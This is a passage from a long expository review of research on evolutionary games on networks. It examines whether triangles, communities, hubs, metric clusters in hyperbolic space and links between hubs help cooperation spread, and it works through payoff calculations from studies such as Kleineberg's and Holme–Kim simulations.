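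Their explanation is that triangles give a cooperating neighbour's money more routes to the hub. Without triangles, the hub shares in that neighbour's contributions to two games, the hub's own and the neighbour's. If the hub and the neighbour have a neighbour in common, the hub also shares in the contribution to a third game, hosted by that common neighbour. With n cooperating neighbours of degree k and a multiplier r, the extra income is rn/(k + 1)². For nine cooperating neighbours of degree 3 and a multiplier of 1.8, this is about 1, as much as the hub's entire contribution.

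Rong and colleagues tested the idea by starting simulations with only the largest hub and nine of its neighbours with few links as cooperators. Cooperation spread sooner on the more clustered networks. But they point out that the extra income does not exist in two-player games, where players earn only from their direct neighbours.

### Changing triangles and nothing else

The effect of triangles is hard to isolate on a network with hubs, because it is difficult to add them without changing the network's other properties, even if every node keeps its degree.

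Suppose Ann and Ben each know only two people, both hubs. Ann knows Hal and Gus, and Ben knows Hal and Jo. To link Ann and Ben without changing anyone's degree, the researcher cuts Ann's link to Gus and Ben's link to Jo, then joins Ann to Ben and Gus to Jo. Hal, Ann and Ben now form a triangle. But the swap has also replaced two links between a hub and a small player with one link between small players and one between hubs. Many such swaps make the network more assortative. They also create the links between hubs that the hub account relies on, so a rise in cooperation after this rewiring could support either side.

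Pusch, Weber and Porto (2008) varied degree correlation and added clustering on scale-free networks. Either feature could greatly help cooperation compared with fully randomised scale-free networks, even at a high temptation to defect. This makes the confound more serious, because degree correlations that change along with clustering could affect cooperation themselves.

The Holme–Kim model largely avoids the problem because it adds triangles as the network grows. Assenza and colleagues found assortativity close to zero at every level of clustering, and the average degree of a node's neighbours hardly depended on the node's own degree. Their study is the best available evidence that triangles themselves help cooperation on scale-free networks. It isn't quite conclusive, because assortativity averages over all links and would barely change if there were a few more or fewer links among the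 largest hubs. Triangles near the hubs also don't always go with more cooperation. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* reports a set of networks on which clustering around cooperating hubs rose while cooperation fell.

Another solution is to give every player the same degree, which rules out degree correlations. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, started from rings and lattices on which everyone had 4, 6 or 8 neighbours and swapped links until the clustering coefficient reached a chosen value. In their game, a defector gets t from a cooperator, who loses t − 1. Players copied their most successful neighbour, though a rule with some randomness gave similar results.

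When half of the players cooperated at the start, the original rings and lattices ended with more cooperators than fully random networks did, which agrees with the case for triangles. But between these extremes, cooperation did not rise steadily with clustering. On rings, rewiring a very small number of links cut cooperation abruptly. At the same clustering coefficient, networks made from rings had fewer cooperators than networks made from lattices, so the coefficient alone cannot predict the outcome. A square lattice and a random network, both with four neighbours per player, gave very different levels of cooperation although neither had appreciable clustering.

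The result reversed when only a tenth of the players cooperated at the start. Many runs ended with no cooperators, more often on lattices than on random networks. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman explain this by looking at the smallest groups that can grow.

On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, three cooperators who are all linked to each other each earn 2 − 6(t − 1), because their other six neighbours defect. Some defectors outside the group are linked to two of its members and earn 2t, which is more than the cooperators earn whenever t is above 1. On a random network, three connected cooperators usually form a line, and an outside defector is usually linked to only one of them and earns t. The middle cooperator earns more than this defector when t is below 8/7, so the group can expand.

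A square of four cooperators expands on the lattice, because each member has three cooperating neighbours and no outsider has more than two of them as neighbours. If half the players cooperate at the start, such squares are common. If only a tenth do, the chance that a given square is all cooperators is 1 in 10,000, so a lattice of 1,000 players will usually have none. A square of cooperators can still fail, because single cooperators nearby raise the earnings of the defectors around it.

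Like the Holme–Kim simulations at high temptation, these results suggest that dense neighbourhoods help cooperators who are already numerous but can hurt a few isolated ones. This is because, as in the small payoff count above, triangles that share sides let outsiders reach several cooperators at once. Most lattices with many neighbours per player contain many such triangles.

*Prisoner's Dilemma on Graphs with Large Girth* (Manshadi and Saberi, 2011) contains a proof that points to the same conclusion. It covers networks in which every player has k neighbours and the shortest cycle, whose length is called the girth, has at least 7 links, so there are no triangles. Two neighbouring cooperators start among defectors in a donation game, and players copy a random neighbour with a very slight preference for those who earn more. If payoffs had no influence, the cooperators would take over a population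 of n players with probability 2/n. In large enough populations, the probability is higher than this if the benefit of helping is more than k²/(k − 1) times its cost, or about 5.3 times for k = 4.

Short cycles can hinder cooperation by giving cooperators and defectors the same neighbours. Suppose a player may copy either a cooperating neighbour or a defecting one. If these two share all their neighbours, which requires cycles of four links, they receive the same benefits, and the defector earns more because it bears no costs. If their neighbourhoods are separate, the cooperator tends to have more cooperating neighbours, since strategies spread locally by copying, and the extra benefits can cover its costs. Manshadi and Saberi also found networks with many cycles of three or four links on which cooperation tends to fall.

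The proof concerns players who almost ignore payoffs, and none of them is a hub. It therefore does not contradict the gains in cooperation that Assenza and colleagues found among players who never copied anyone who earned less. It fits the lattice studies, in which triangles helped cooperation when players followed payoffs closely and hindered it when copying was noisy.

### Communities in real and artificial networks

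A community is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network. Communities often, but not always, contain many triangles.

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on two networks taken from records of real contacts. One links people at a Spanish university who had emailed each other. The other links users of the encryption program PGP who had vouched for each other's keys. Players accumulated payoffs and copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood. Each data point averages 1,000 runs that began with half the players cooperating.

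| | University email | PGP users |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,133 | 10,680 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Assortativity | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Cooperation as b rises from 1 towards 2 | Falls from nearly 100% to about 15% | Changes by 10% at most |
| Effect of random rewiring at low b | Lowers cooperation | Raises it |
| Effect of random rewiring at high b | Raises cooperation | Lowers it |
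| Links between communities | Many | Few |
| Degrees within communities | Fairly even | Very uneven |

The two networks have almost the same clustering coefficient, but they respond to temptation in completely different ways. Randomly rewiring them while keeping every player's degree unchanged made them behave alike. So the arrangement of the links mattered, but the amount of clustering cannot explain the difference.

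Lozano and colleagues attribute the difference between the PGP and email networks to their communities. Communities in the PGP network have local hubs, members with far more links inside the community than its average member. Most members are linked to the local hub and tend to copy it, so if one of them picks up a different strategy from outside, the hub's influence stops it from spreading. The email communities have no local hubs, and many links connect one community to another, so a change in one can easily reach the rest.

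To test this, Lozano and colleagues built artificial networks of 10,000 players in 75 communities. They built the communities in some networks with the Barabási–Albert method, which produces hubs, and wired those in others at random. They joined the communities with either many or few links. Communities with hubs and few outside links reproduced the steady cooperation of the PGP network, and randomly wired communities with many outside links reproduced the decline on the email network. Cooperation was high and fairly stable when the communities had hubs and there were more links between communities.

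These artificial networks had clustering coefficients of only 0.03 to 0.09, so the pattern doesn't depend on having many triangles. It does depend on local hubs. In the PGP-like network, the hubs mainly provided stability. Cooperation stayed close to its starting level of 50%, which Lozano and colleagues attribute to players keeping their strategies, though they report that other starting levels gave similar results on the real networks. Still, a community that follows its hub will hold on to defection as firmly as to cooperation.

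Cooper, Lewis-Pye and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing social cooperation*, looked for a network on which cooperation would win almost every time. Cooperation did not win that reliably in their simulations on Barabási–Albert networks, where runs with the same settings split into high-cooperation and low-cooperation groups. Average cooperation fell quickly once each new node added more than two links.

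The proposed alternative is the Community-Hub model, in which each new node either founds a community or joins an existing one. A founder becomes its community's hub and links to the hubs of other communities, while a node that joins links mostly to the community's better-connected members. Only founders count as hubs, whatever their degree, and they made up about 7% of nodes in the main simulations. Three settings control the number of communities, the number of links hubs have to each other, and the share of other members' links that stay inside their community.

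Cooper and colleagues used the weak prisoner's dilemma, accumulated payoffs and the Fermi rule with low noise. With suitable settings, cooperation was close to 100% across a wide range of network sizes and average degrees, and still about 94% at b = 2. These levels required many small communities, hubs with roughly two to four times as many starting links as other nodes, and ordinary members with almost no links outside their own community. As the share of links kept inside communities rose from zero to a half, cooperation fell or stayed the same, and it increased only when the share rose beyond a half.

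These networks were not scale-free, and they had about 100 times the clustering of comparable Barabási–Albert networks. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless doubt that clustering explains the high level of cooperation. Adding links to a Barabási–Albert network raises its clustering but lowers cooperation, and other networks with similar or higher clustering had not produced as much cooperation. They attribute it to the same feedback that favours cooperating hubs on Barabási–Albert networks. Small communities speed up this feedback because most members are close to the hub. When they limited communities to 30 members, cooperation at b = 2 rose from about 94% to over 96%.

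In this model, communities make the hub mechanism more reliable. Cooper and colleagues add that the mechanism depends on accumulated payoffs, and that hubs might need another source of influence if players compared averaged payoffs. *Prisoner's Dilemma on community networks* also attributes cooperation partly to hubs. It found that cooperation rose when there were fewer links both within and between communities, and that direct links between hubs helped greatly.

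Gianetto and Heydari offer the clearest case of communities supporting cooperation without hubs. They used averaged payoffs, which remove most of a hub's advantage, and players who remember their opponent's last move. Across the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift game, stag hunt and harmony game combined, their most cooperative network had small, tightly knit groups with few links between them. The Barabási–Albert network was the least cooperative, below even a population in which everyone meets everyone, although it did better than that population in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

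Part of this gap may come from a lack of cycles rather than from hubs. The Barabási–Albert network in the comparison had no cycles of any length, and Gianetto and Heydari suspect that this contributed to its poor result. Average cooperation across the four games rose when they added links that created long cycles and fell when they split a long cycle into shorter ones. Groups also had to be small or sparse to do well, because networks with large, densely connected groups came close to an unstructured population. Joining neighbouring groups with single links that created no new triangles raised cooperation by about 1% per link.

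## Clusters of similar nodes compared with hubs

Most studies of triangles and communities compare networks that differ in both hubs and local structure. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, by Kaj-Kolja Kleineberg, compares the effects of hubs and local structure on the same networks. Half of the players always start as cooperators, placed either mostly on hubs or together in one region of a hidden space that may underlie the network's links. Placing them on hubs worked better on some networks, and clustering them worked better on others.

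### The hidden space

Real networks usually contain many more triangles than random wiring would produce. One possible reason is that nodes tend to link to similar nodes, and two nodes that both resemble a third usually resemble each other. Kleineberg used a model of this tendency that places every node on a disc. A node's distance from the centre represents its popularity, or expected degree, with hubs nearest the centre. Its angle represents similarity, so two biologists who study the same protein would have nearly the same angle. The two coordinates are independent, so hubs can lie in any direction.

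Distances on the disc follow hyperbolic geometry, in which the available space grows exponentially away from the centre. If two nodes lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from the centre and their angles differ by Δθ, the distance x between them satisfies

cosh x = cosh r₁ cosh r₂ − sinh r₁ sinh r₂ cos Δθ,

and the model links them with probability

1/(1 + exp[(x − R)/(2τ)]),

where R is the radius of the disc and τ is a parameter called the temperature. (It has nothing to do with the temptation T.)

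For most pairs, these formulas give a link probability of about 1/(1 + (Δθ/φ)^(1/τ)), where the pair's reach φ is an angle proportional to the product of the two nodes' expected degrees. Suppose two nodes with few links have a reach of 1°. A hub with ten times their expected degree has a reach of 10° with each of them, and two such hubs have a reach of 100°, so hubs are likely to be linked even if they are quite dissimilar.

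The temperature τ determines how sharply the chance of a link falls when two nodes are farther apart than their reach. Two nodes separated by exactly their reach have an even chance of a link at any temperature. At twice their reach, the chance is about 9% if τ is 0.3 and 27% if τ is 0.7. At ten times their reach, the chances are about 0.05% and 3.6%. At low temperatures, nearly all links join nodes that are close together, allowing for their popularity, while high temperatures add random long-range links.

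The triangles come from the triangle inequality, the rule that two points cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances to a third. If Bea and Cal are both close to Ann, they cannot be very far from each other, so they are probably linked too. Random long-range links weaken this effect. In two example networks with gamma at 2.6, the clustering coefficient was 0.6 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.25 at a temperature of 0.7.

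For a real network, researchers look for the coordinates that make the observed links most likely under the model. A metric cluster is a group of nodes whose angles all fall within one range.

### Clusters from a random start

Kleineberg first checked whether such clusters form on their own. The network had 5,000 players, a gamma of 2.8 and a clustering coefficient of about 0.5. A random half of the players started as cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. This is a donation game in which cooperating takes 0.2 from a player's payoff and adds 1.2 to the neighbour's. Players updated their strategies by the Fermi rule with K = 0.5, using accumulated payoffs.

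Cooperation fell at first, and the remaining cooperators became concentrated in a few ranges of the angle. Cooperation then spread outwards from those ranges until only players at the borders of the clusters were still changing strategy.

Kleineberg measured the effect over 1,000 runs on networks of 20,000 players using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A walk once around the circle passes a growing share of all cooperators and covers a growing share of the circle. The statistic is the largest gap between these two shares at any point on the walk. Kleineberg calculated it for cooperators and for defectors, then averaged the two values, weighted by each group's share of the population. The value for cooperators is close to 0 when they are evenly scattered and 0.5 when they fill exactly the first half of the circle.

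The average score rose for the first 100 to 1,000 generations and then levelled off. By the end, a large share of runs scored close to 0, because the score must be low when nearly everyone plays the same strategy, and more runs had reached almost full cooperation. The other runs scored around 0.2. This is more clustering than it may seem, because the score depends on where the walk begins. The same half-circle of cooperators scores only 0.25 if it starts a quarter of the way round, and several small clusters usually score less than one large one.

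Some of this clustering would occur even if payoffs had no influence. Players copy their neighbours, who usually have similar angles, so players with similar angles end up behaving alike. But copying alone would not favour cooperators over defectors, so it does not explain why cooperation recovered and spread from the clusters.

### The contest

For the contest, half of the players still began as cooperators, but Kleineberg chose that half in one of three ways: at random, with odds proportional to degree, or by sorting all players by angle and taking the first half, which makes one large metric cluster. A start counted as successful if, averaged over 50 runs, more than 30% of players were cooperating after 200,000 update steps.

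The second arrangement favours hubs, but it also includes many other players because it draws half of the population, and hubs make up far less than half. If a player with 5 links has a 50% chance of being drawn, a player with 2 links has a 24% chance and a player with 30 links has a 98% chance.

Two of the networks came from real data. One maps the Internet under the IPv6 addressing standard, linking organisations that exchange traffic. The other links scientists who co-wrote papers on molecular networks posted on the preprint server arXiv.

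| Network | Players | Gamma | Clustering coefficient | Start that succeeded over the wider range of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 Internet | 5,162 | 2.1 | 0.22 | Hubs |
| arXiv co-authors | 1,905 | 3.9 | 0.66 | Metric cluster |
| Synthetic | 20,000 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Hubs |
| Synthetic | 20,000 | 2.9 | 0.6 | Metric cluster |

For some values of T and S on the Internet network, only the hub start succeeded. On the co-author network, the metric cluster was the only start to succeed for some values, but the hub start never was.

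The two real networks differ in size, gamma and clustering, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Kleineberg therefore varied gamma and clustering separately on synthetic networks of 20,000 players with an average degree of about 6. The payoffs were harsher for cooperators, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, so helping gave the recipient three times what the helper lost, instead of six times as before.

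With a random start, cooperation ended very low on every network. With the hub start, it ended high if gamma was low enough, and clustering extended the range of gamma over which this happened, in line with the Holme–Kim results. On networks whose degrees were less unequal but still scale-free, the hubs no longer sustained cooperation and defection took over. The metric cluster survived on the less unequal networks if they had enough triangles, but collapsed when gamma was too low.

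Kleineberg also tested a group of cooperators who were connected to one another but not chosen by angle. Kleineberg removed players at random until the largest connected piece contained half of the original population, then made the players in that piece the cooperators. They fared as badly as randomly placed cooperators. This group is a useful control because it is the same size as the metric cluster and is also connected. Being connected is evidently not enough to protect cooperators at these payoffs.

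Splitting the cooperators into more, smaller metric clusters lowered final cooperation. When Kleineberg plotted the results against the number of players in each cluster, the curves for networks of different sizes coincided, so survival depends on a cluster's absolute size rather than its share of the network. Kleineberg's approximate conditions for survival are a cluster of more than 1,000 players, a clustering coefficient above 0.5 and gamma above 2.5.

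These conditions come from one pair of payoffs, so they shouldn't be read as general limits. On the co-author network, a starting cluster of only about 950 players still succeeded at some values of T and S.

### Links across the border

Kleineberg explains the results by counting the links between cooperators and defectors. In a small example network where a quarter of the players cooperate, a connected group scattered over all angles has 125 links to defectors. A metric cluster of the same size has 53, mostly at its two ends.

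These links affect both what a cooperator earns and whom it can copy. At T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, a cooperator with six neighbours earns 6 if all of them cooperate but only 1.5 if three do. A defector with six neighbours, three of them cooperators, earns 4.5. After a random start, most players have a mixed neighbourhood like this, and under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5, a cooperator who earns 1.5 copies a defector who earns 4.5 more than 99% of the time. Inside a metric cluster, most cooperators have no defecting neighbour to copy.

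At the border, strategies can change in either direction. A cooperator with three defecting neighbours is likely to copy one of them if it picks that neighbour for comparison. But a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 3 and will usually copy a cooperator that has five cooperating neighbours out of six and earns 4.5.

The three survival conditions all reduce the share of links that cross the cluster's border. A larger cluster has only two ends, so a smaller fraction of its members are near an end. More clustering means a lower temperature and so fewer random long-range links. A higher gamma means fewer large hubs. Hubs link to players at many angles, so they connect defectors to cooperators deep inside the cluster.

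This last point is the main challenge to the hub account, because it means hubs can also harm cooperation. A hub's long reach lets it influence many players, but it also breaks down the separation that protects a metric cluster. Kleineberg concludes that heterogeneity can hinder cooperation when cooperators start out clustered.

Payoffs can also explain why hubs fail at higher gamma. In this game, a cooperating hub with k links earns 0.25k if half of its neighbours cooperate. With 100 links it earns 25, more than any defector with six links can. With 20 links it earns only 5, less than the 6 that a defector earns from four cooperating neighbours. By a rough calculation for networks of this size and average degree, players with more than 100 links hold 15 to 20% of all link-ends when gamma is 2.4, but only about 4% when it is 2.9. At the higher gamma, few players therefore have a neighbour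 with enough links to earn more than nearby defectors when half of its own neighbours defect.

### Sustaining cooperation and spreading it

The threshold for success in the contest was 30% cooperation, which Kleineberg describes as arbitrary. Every run started with 50% cooperation, so a metric cluster could lose up to two-fifths of its members and still count as just as successful as hubs that converted nearly the whole network.

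At the harsher payoffs, this difference is large. Kleineberg tested metric clusters on networks of increasing size, with gamma at 2.9 and clustering at 0.6. Final cooperation rose with network size but levelled off close to 50%. The cluster survived but didn't spread much. When starting with cooperators on the hubs worked, the network became highly cooperative. If success had required 60% cooperation, the metric cluster would have failed on these networks at any size.

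Metric clusters sustain existing cooperation in conditions where hubs cannot. Hubs can spread cooperation to players who began as defectors if inequality is great enough. Clusters can also do this when exploitation is less harmful, as they did from random starts at T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, although hubs were present in those networks and may have contributed.

At T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, none of the networks reached high cooperation from a random start, so the surviving clusters existed only because Kleineberg placed them there at the start. Kleineberg argues that a clustered start may be more realistic than a random one. For example, Internet nodes in the same country lie close together on the map, and countries differ in their attitudes towards climate change. The argument is plausible for behaviour that follows nationality or profession, but it doesn't explain how cooperation first becomes common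 in one such group.

The comparison changes where cooperators start but leaves the network's hubs in place. Angle and popularity are independent, so a metric cluster covering half the circle contains about half of the hubs, all of which start as cooperators. The cluster's success therefore does not show that cooperation can succeed without hubs. Showing that would require removing the cluster's hubs or making them defect. The hub start also has an advantage, because it gives cooperators more than half of the network's link-ends, while the metric cluster gives them only about half. The cluster still did better at higher gamma, so its success there is more impressive than the equal numbers of cooperators suggest.

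The real networks provide less evidence than the synthetic ones. The co-author network's gamma is outside the usual scale-free range, so its results cannot show that clusters are more effective than hubs on scale-free networks. The evidence for that conclusion comes from the synthetic networks with gamma between about 2.5 and 3, where hubs are already much less dominant than on the Internet network.

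### Whether real networks have a hidden space

The synthetic networks have a hidden space by construction. For real networks, Kleineberg relied on a proof that a high clustering coefficient implies one. *Clustering Implies Geometry in Networks* (Krioukov, 2016) showed that random networks with sufficiently strong clustering are equivalent to networks built from positions on a line. But the proof assumes that every node has the same expected degree and expected clustering, so it does not directly cover networks with hubs.

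Later work has weakened the inference. Aliakbarisani, Boguñá and Serrano (2025), in *Clustering Does Not Always Imply Latent Geometry*, proved that a scale-free network built from a uniform hidden space must be self-similar. After the nodes with few links are removed from such a network, what remains has the same structure as the whole, apart from its average degree. They then rewired networks to have many triangles without using any hidden space, and these networks were not self-similar. An Internet network, a network of PGP users and a network of astrophysics co-authors were all self-similar, but this doesn't prove that they have a hidden space, since some self-similar networks have none.

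*Clustering without geometry in sparse networks with independent edges* (Catanzaro, van der Hofstad and Garlaschelli, 2026) describes another way to get triangles without geometry. In its model, each node has a weight, and the weights are so unequal that their theoretical mean is infinite. The heaviest nodes become hubs that are densely linked to one another. Most other nodes have only a few links, largely to these hubs, so their neighbours are usually linked to each other, which completes triangles. The resulting networks have a gamma of 2.

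This matters most for the Internet network, whose gamma of 2.1 is close to that value and whose clustering coefficient is only 0.22. Its hubs could account for some of its triangles. *An anomalous topological phase transition in spatial random graphs* (van der Kolk, Serrano and Boguñá, 2021) also reports a middle ground. When a hidden space has too little influence on the links, clustering vanishes as a network grows, but so slowly that some real networks with fairly high clustering may belong to this regime.

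If the angles on the Internet network mean little, a group of players chosen by angle would have many links to the outside, and hubs would have done better there partly because the cluster was poorly chosen. But weak geometry cannot fully explain the hubs' advantage, because they also did better on the synthetic network with a gamma of 2.4 and a clustering coefficient of 0.5.

The explanation based on border links does not require the hidden space to be real. Cooperators need to form a large group with few links to defectors, and the communities in the network of PGP users may meet that condition whether or not their members have positions on a hidden disc. Running the contest on networks with the same degrees and clustering, but no hidden space, would show whether geometry has any further effect.

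### Later studies of geometry and cooperation

No replication of the contest seems to have been published as of late 2026, and there is little related work. In *The impact of complex interactions on the evolution of cooperation*, Duh, Gosak and Perc (2025) cited only Kleineberg's paper and two of their own as studies of evolutionary games on hyperbolic networks.

Of those two, *Public goods games on random hyperbolic graphs*, by Duh, Gosak and Perc, is the closest to a test of Kleineberg's conclusion about heterogeneity. It found that more heterogeneous networks promote cooperation in hyperbolic space. This doesn't contradict Kleineberg, who found that heterogeneity hinders cooperation only when cooperators begin in a metric cluster, because Duh, Gosak and Perc used a different game and a random start. But it does suggest that heterogeneity hinders cooperation only in special cases.

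Duh and colleagues also let players swap places during the game, and cooperation suffered whether the swapped players were similar or very different. Swapping would break up metric clusters, so the result fits Kleineberg's account. It could also fit the hub account, at least when a player at the edge of the disc swaps with a hub. A later study, *Unexpected paths to cooperation on tied hyperbolic networks* (2023), joined two such networks so that payoffs in one affected payoffs in the other. Swapping players within one network could destroy cooperation there while strongly promoting it in the other.

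*Topological enslavement in evolutionary games on correlated multiplex networks* (Kleineberg and Helbing, 2017) uses a version of the same geometric model in which the same players take part in several networks, or layers, such as work and family. A player can cooperate in one layer and defect in another. Others see only its average payoff across all layers, and copy its strategy in the layer they share.

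In one example, a player is the hub of three layers, each with four leaves, at T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The hub cooperates in the first layer and loses 0.5 there, while a defecting leaf earns 1.5. But the hub earns enough in the other two layers to bring its average to about 1.8, compared with the leaf's 0.2, so the leaf copies the hub and starts to cooperate.

When the same players were hubs in all 16 layers, about half of the layers ended in nearly full cooperation and the rest in nearly full defection, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game. When only 30% of players started as cooperators, about 30% of the layers became cooperative. Whether players had similar angles in different layers made little difference. Hubs therefore decided the outcome by spreading whichever strategy they happened to start with, cooperation or defection. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in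 multiplex networks* (2026), a review, notes that defectors can survive this way in harmony games that would end in full cooperation on a single network.

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) compares a lattice with a random network, both with 10,000 players who have eight neighbours each, so there are no hubs. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperation on the lattice stays high until the temptation reaches about 1.55, but on the random network it has already dropped to 19% at 1.45. Geometry therefore helps cooperators considerably even when all players have the same number of neighbours. Above about 1.67 the advantage disappears, and cooperators nearly die out on both networks. The few survivors form solid rectangles on the lattice and stars on the random network, each star consisting of a cooperator and its eight cooperating neighbours.

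In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) tested how well hubs spread cooperation. Their 2,400 players met in groups of two or three, and the number of groups per player followed a power law. Only 5% of players started as cooperators. Cooperation took over at a much lower ratio of benefit to cost when these were the players in the most groups than when they were the players in the fewest. Starting with the least connected players as cooperators was worse for cooperation than having no network structure.

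Llabrés and colleagues also used a much stricter test than Kleineberg. They looked for the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation could settle above 80%. When cooperation started from the hubs, this ratio was lower at gammas of 2.1, 2.5 and 3 than on a network where everyone belonged to the same number of groups. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a metric cluster, which would have to grow from 5% of the population to more than 80%.

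## How the links between hubs change the result

Researchers have rewired networks without changing anyone's degree and found that the share of cooperators varies a great deal. So how well cooperation does depends not only on the hubs but also on who is linked to whom.

### Swapping links

Researchers do this with the link swaps described earlier. Suppose Hal and Gus are hubs with ten links each, and Ann and Ben have two links each. Replacing the links Hal–Ann and Gus–Ben with Hal–Gus and Ann–Ben brings the hubs together, and the reverse swap separates them. If Hal and Gus are already linked, the swap would give them a second link, so the computer skips it under the rule in *Improving Network Degree Correlation by Degree-preserving Rewiring* (2024).

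The S-metric measures how far such swaps have gone. It is based on a sum over all links, where each link contributes the product of the degrees at its two ends. The two links contribute 10 × 2 + 10 × 2 = 40 before the swap and 10 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 104 after it. The S-metric is the whole sum divided by the largest sum possible for the same degrees, so it is 1 when hubs are linked to hubs as much as the degrees allow.

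Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005) proposed the measure in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* because networks with the same degrees can otherwise have very little in common. They drew four possible layouts for a small part of the Internet, all with identical degrees. Removing the best-connected nodes broke one layout into pieces. In another, those nodes were at the edge of the network, and removing them reduced its capacity to carry traffic by only about 8%.

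When the degrees are fixed, assortativity increases linearly with the S-metric. Assortativity can be negative, while the lowest possible S-metric is usually well above 0. Brunson (2013), in *The S-metric, the Beichl-Cloteaux approximation, and preferential attachment*, also describes a version of the S-metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

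### Randomising a Barabási–Albert network

Santos and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in 2006, using Barabási–Albert networks and randomised copies with the same degrees. On the randomised copies, cooperators outnumbered defectors throughout the snowdrift region and survived in a larger part of the prisoner's dilemma region than on networks with only mild differences in degree.

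Cooperators did even better on the original networks than on the randomised copies. They eliminated defectors in parts of the stag hunt region where the two had coexisted on the copies, and in the prisoner's dilemma they survived at a lower sucker's payoff. Unequal degrees therefore help cooperators even when the wiring is random, but some of their success on Barabási–Albert networks comes from how those networks are wired.

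Santos and Pacheco removed the links between hubs in 2005. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2009) reports that cooperation fell noticeably but stayed above its level on networks whose nodes have equal or nearly equal degrees. Deleting a link also lowers the degree of the hubs at both ends, so swapping links is a cleaner test of how links between hubs affect cooperation.

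Poncela and colleagues studied how randomising affects the core of permanent cooperators. They used networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 4 and ran the weak prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times for each value of b. The randomised networks had a level of cooperation between that of Barabási–Albert networks and that of random networks with mild inequality. But fewer players cooperated permanently than on either, and for b between 1.2 and 1.9 most of the population kept switching strategies. In some runs the permanent cooperators formed several separate groups instead of one core, which left them more exposed to players who might defect. Hubs were still the players most likely to cooperate.

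Both groups of researchers attribute the drop to the loss of links among the oldest players, who are also the hubs. *The configuration model for Barabasi-Albert networks* (2019) gives reason for some caution about this explanation. It reports that finite Barabási–Albert networks are moderately disassortative, so their well-connected players are generally linked to one another less than expected by chance. Randomising such a network should therefore bring its assortativity closer to zero and raise its S-metric.

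Randomising also changes the links among the least connected players. In a Barabási–Albert network with an average degree of 4, two players with the minimum of two links can't be neighbours, because the one who arrived later would have given the other a third link. These players are half the population and hold a quarter of all link-ends. After randomisation, about one link in 16 joins two of them, and roughly 44% of them have at least one such neighbour. Defection can persist in the resulting chains, because a two-link cooperator beside a defector earns at most 1, while the defector earns at least b and has no reason to copy it. The published comparisons don't separate the effect of these chains on the drop from the effect of changes among the hubs.

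Poncela and colleagues also calculated the outcome if only degrees mattered. They assumed that players of the same degree behave alike on average and that links are random. If a link leads to a cooperator with probability l, a cooperator with k links earns kl and a defector with k links earns bkl. At b = 1.5, a defector with ten links would copy only a cooperator with at least 16, but a cooperator with ten links could copy a defector with as few as seven. The calculation describes the outcome well when cooperators start in the best-connected positions, but it does not reproduce the level of cooperation in simulations from arbitrary starts. So even on a randomly wired network, the result depends on which players are neighbours.

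### Keeping hubs apart

Other researchers have swapped links in ways that bring hubs together or separate them. A common method comes from Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov's *Construction and properties of assortative random networks*. It picks two links at a time and, with probability p, links the two best-connected of the four players to each other and links the other two. Otherwise it reconnects the four at random. The higher p is, the more assortative the network becomes.

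In 2007, Rong, Li and Wang studied the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks with different patterns of mixing. Cooperation declined when hubs were closely linked to one another. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014) summarises their explanation for the opposite case, in which isolated hubs give cooperators a refuge from invading defectors. However, in *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008) reported that isolating the hubs raised cooperation when the temptation to defect was very high, but lowered it when temptation was moderate and copying was noisy.

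Studies of other games have found similar effects. *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (2009) found that assortative mixing also inhibits cooperation in public goods games. *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes* (2021) found that disassortative networks favoured cooperation when the game was hard for cooperators, while assortative networks favoured it when the game was easy for them.

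This pattern makes sense if isolating hubs from each other helps each one keep the strategy it already has. Separation would then save cooperating hubs where defecting hubs would otherwise convert them, and save defecting hubs where cooperating hubs would otherwise win.

The structured scale-free network that Li and colleagues used in 2009 shows how much cooperation can fall when hubs are isolated from each other. It starts with m active players, all linked to each other. Each new player links to all the active ones and becomes active, and then one active player becomes inactive and gains no further links. Players with few links are the most likely to become inactive. With suitable settings, gamma is 3, as in a Barabási–Albert network, but the network looks like a long chain of dense clusters, with a clustering coefficient of about 0.83.

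Up to b = 1.4, everyone cooperated on both kinds of network. Above that, cooperation on the structured network fell quickly. At b = 2 it was half the Barabási–Albert level when players had four links on average, and zero when they had eight. This happened even though clustering was higher than on any of the Holme–Kim networks where triangles had helped cooperation.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between hubs. On average, the shortest path between two hubs with at least 50 links each passed through more than 100 other players, compared with slightly more than one on the Barabási–Albert network. They illustrate the problem with a single player, X, between a cooperating hub and a defecting hub, each with 50 links.

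Suppose b is 1.5 and the defecting hub's leaves have all become defectors. If X defects, it earns 1.5 from the cooperating hub, which earns 49 from its leaves. X picks that hub for comparison half the time and then copies it with probability (49 − 1.5)/75, so it has about a 32% chance of switching to cooperation each generation. Once X cooperates, it earns 1, and the defecting hub earns 1.5 by exploiting it. X then has only about a 0.3% chance of switching back each generation, so it cooperates about 99% of the time. But the defecting hub earns more than X, so it never copies X. It also can't compare itself with the cooperating hub, as it could in the earlier example where the two hubs were linked, so it goes on defecting indefinitely.

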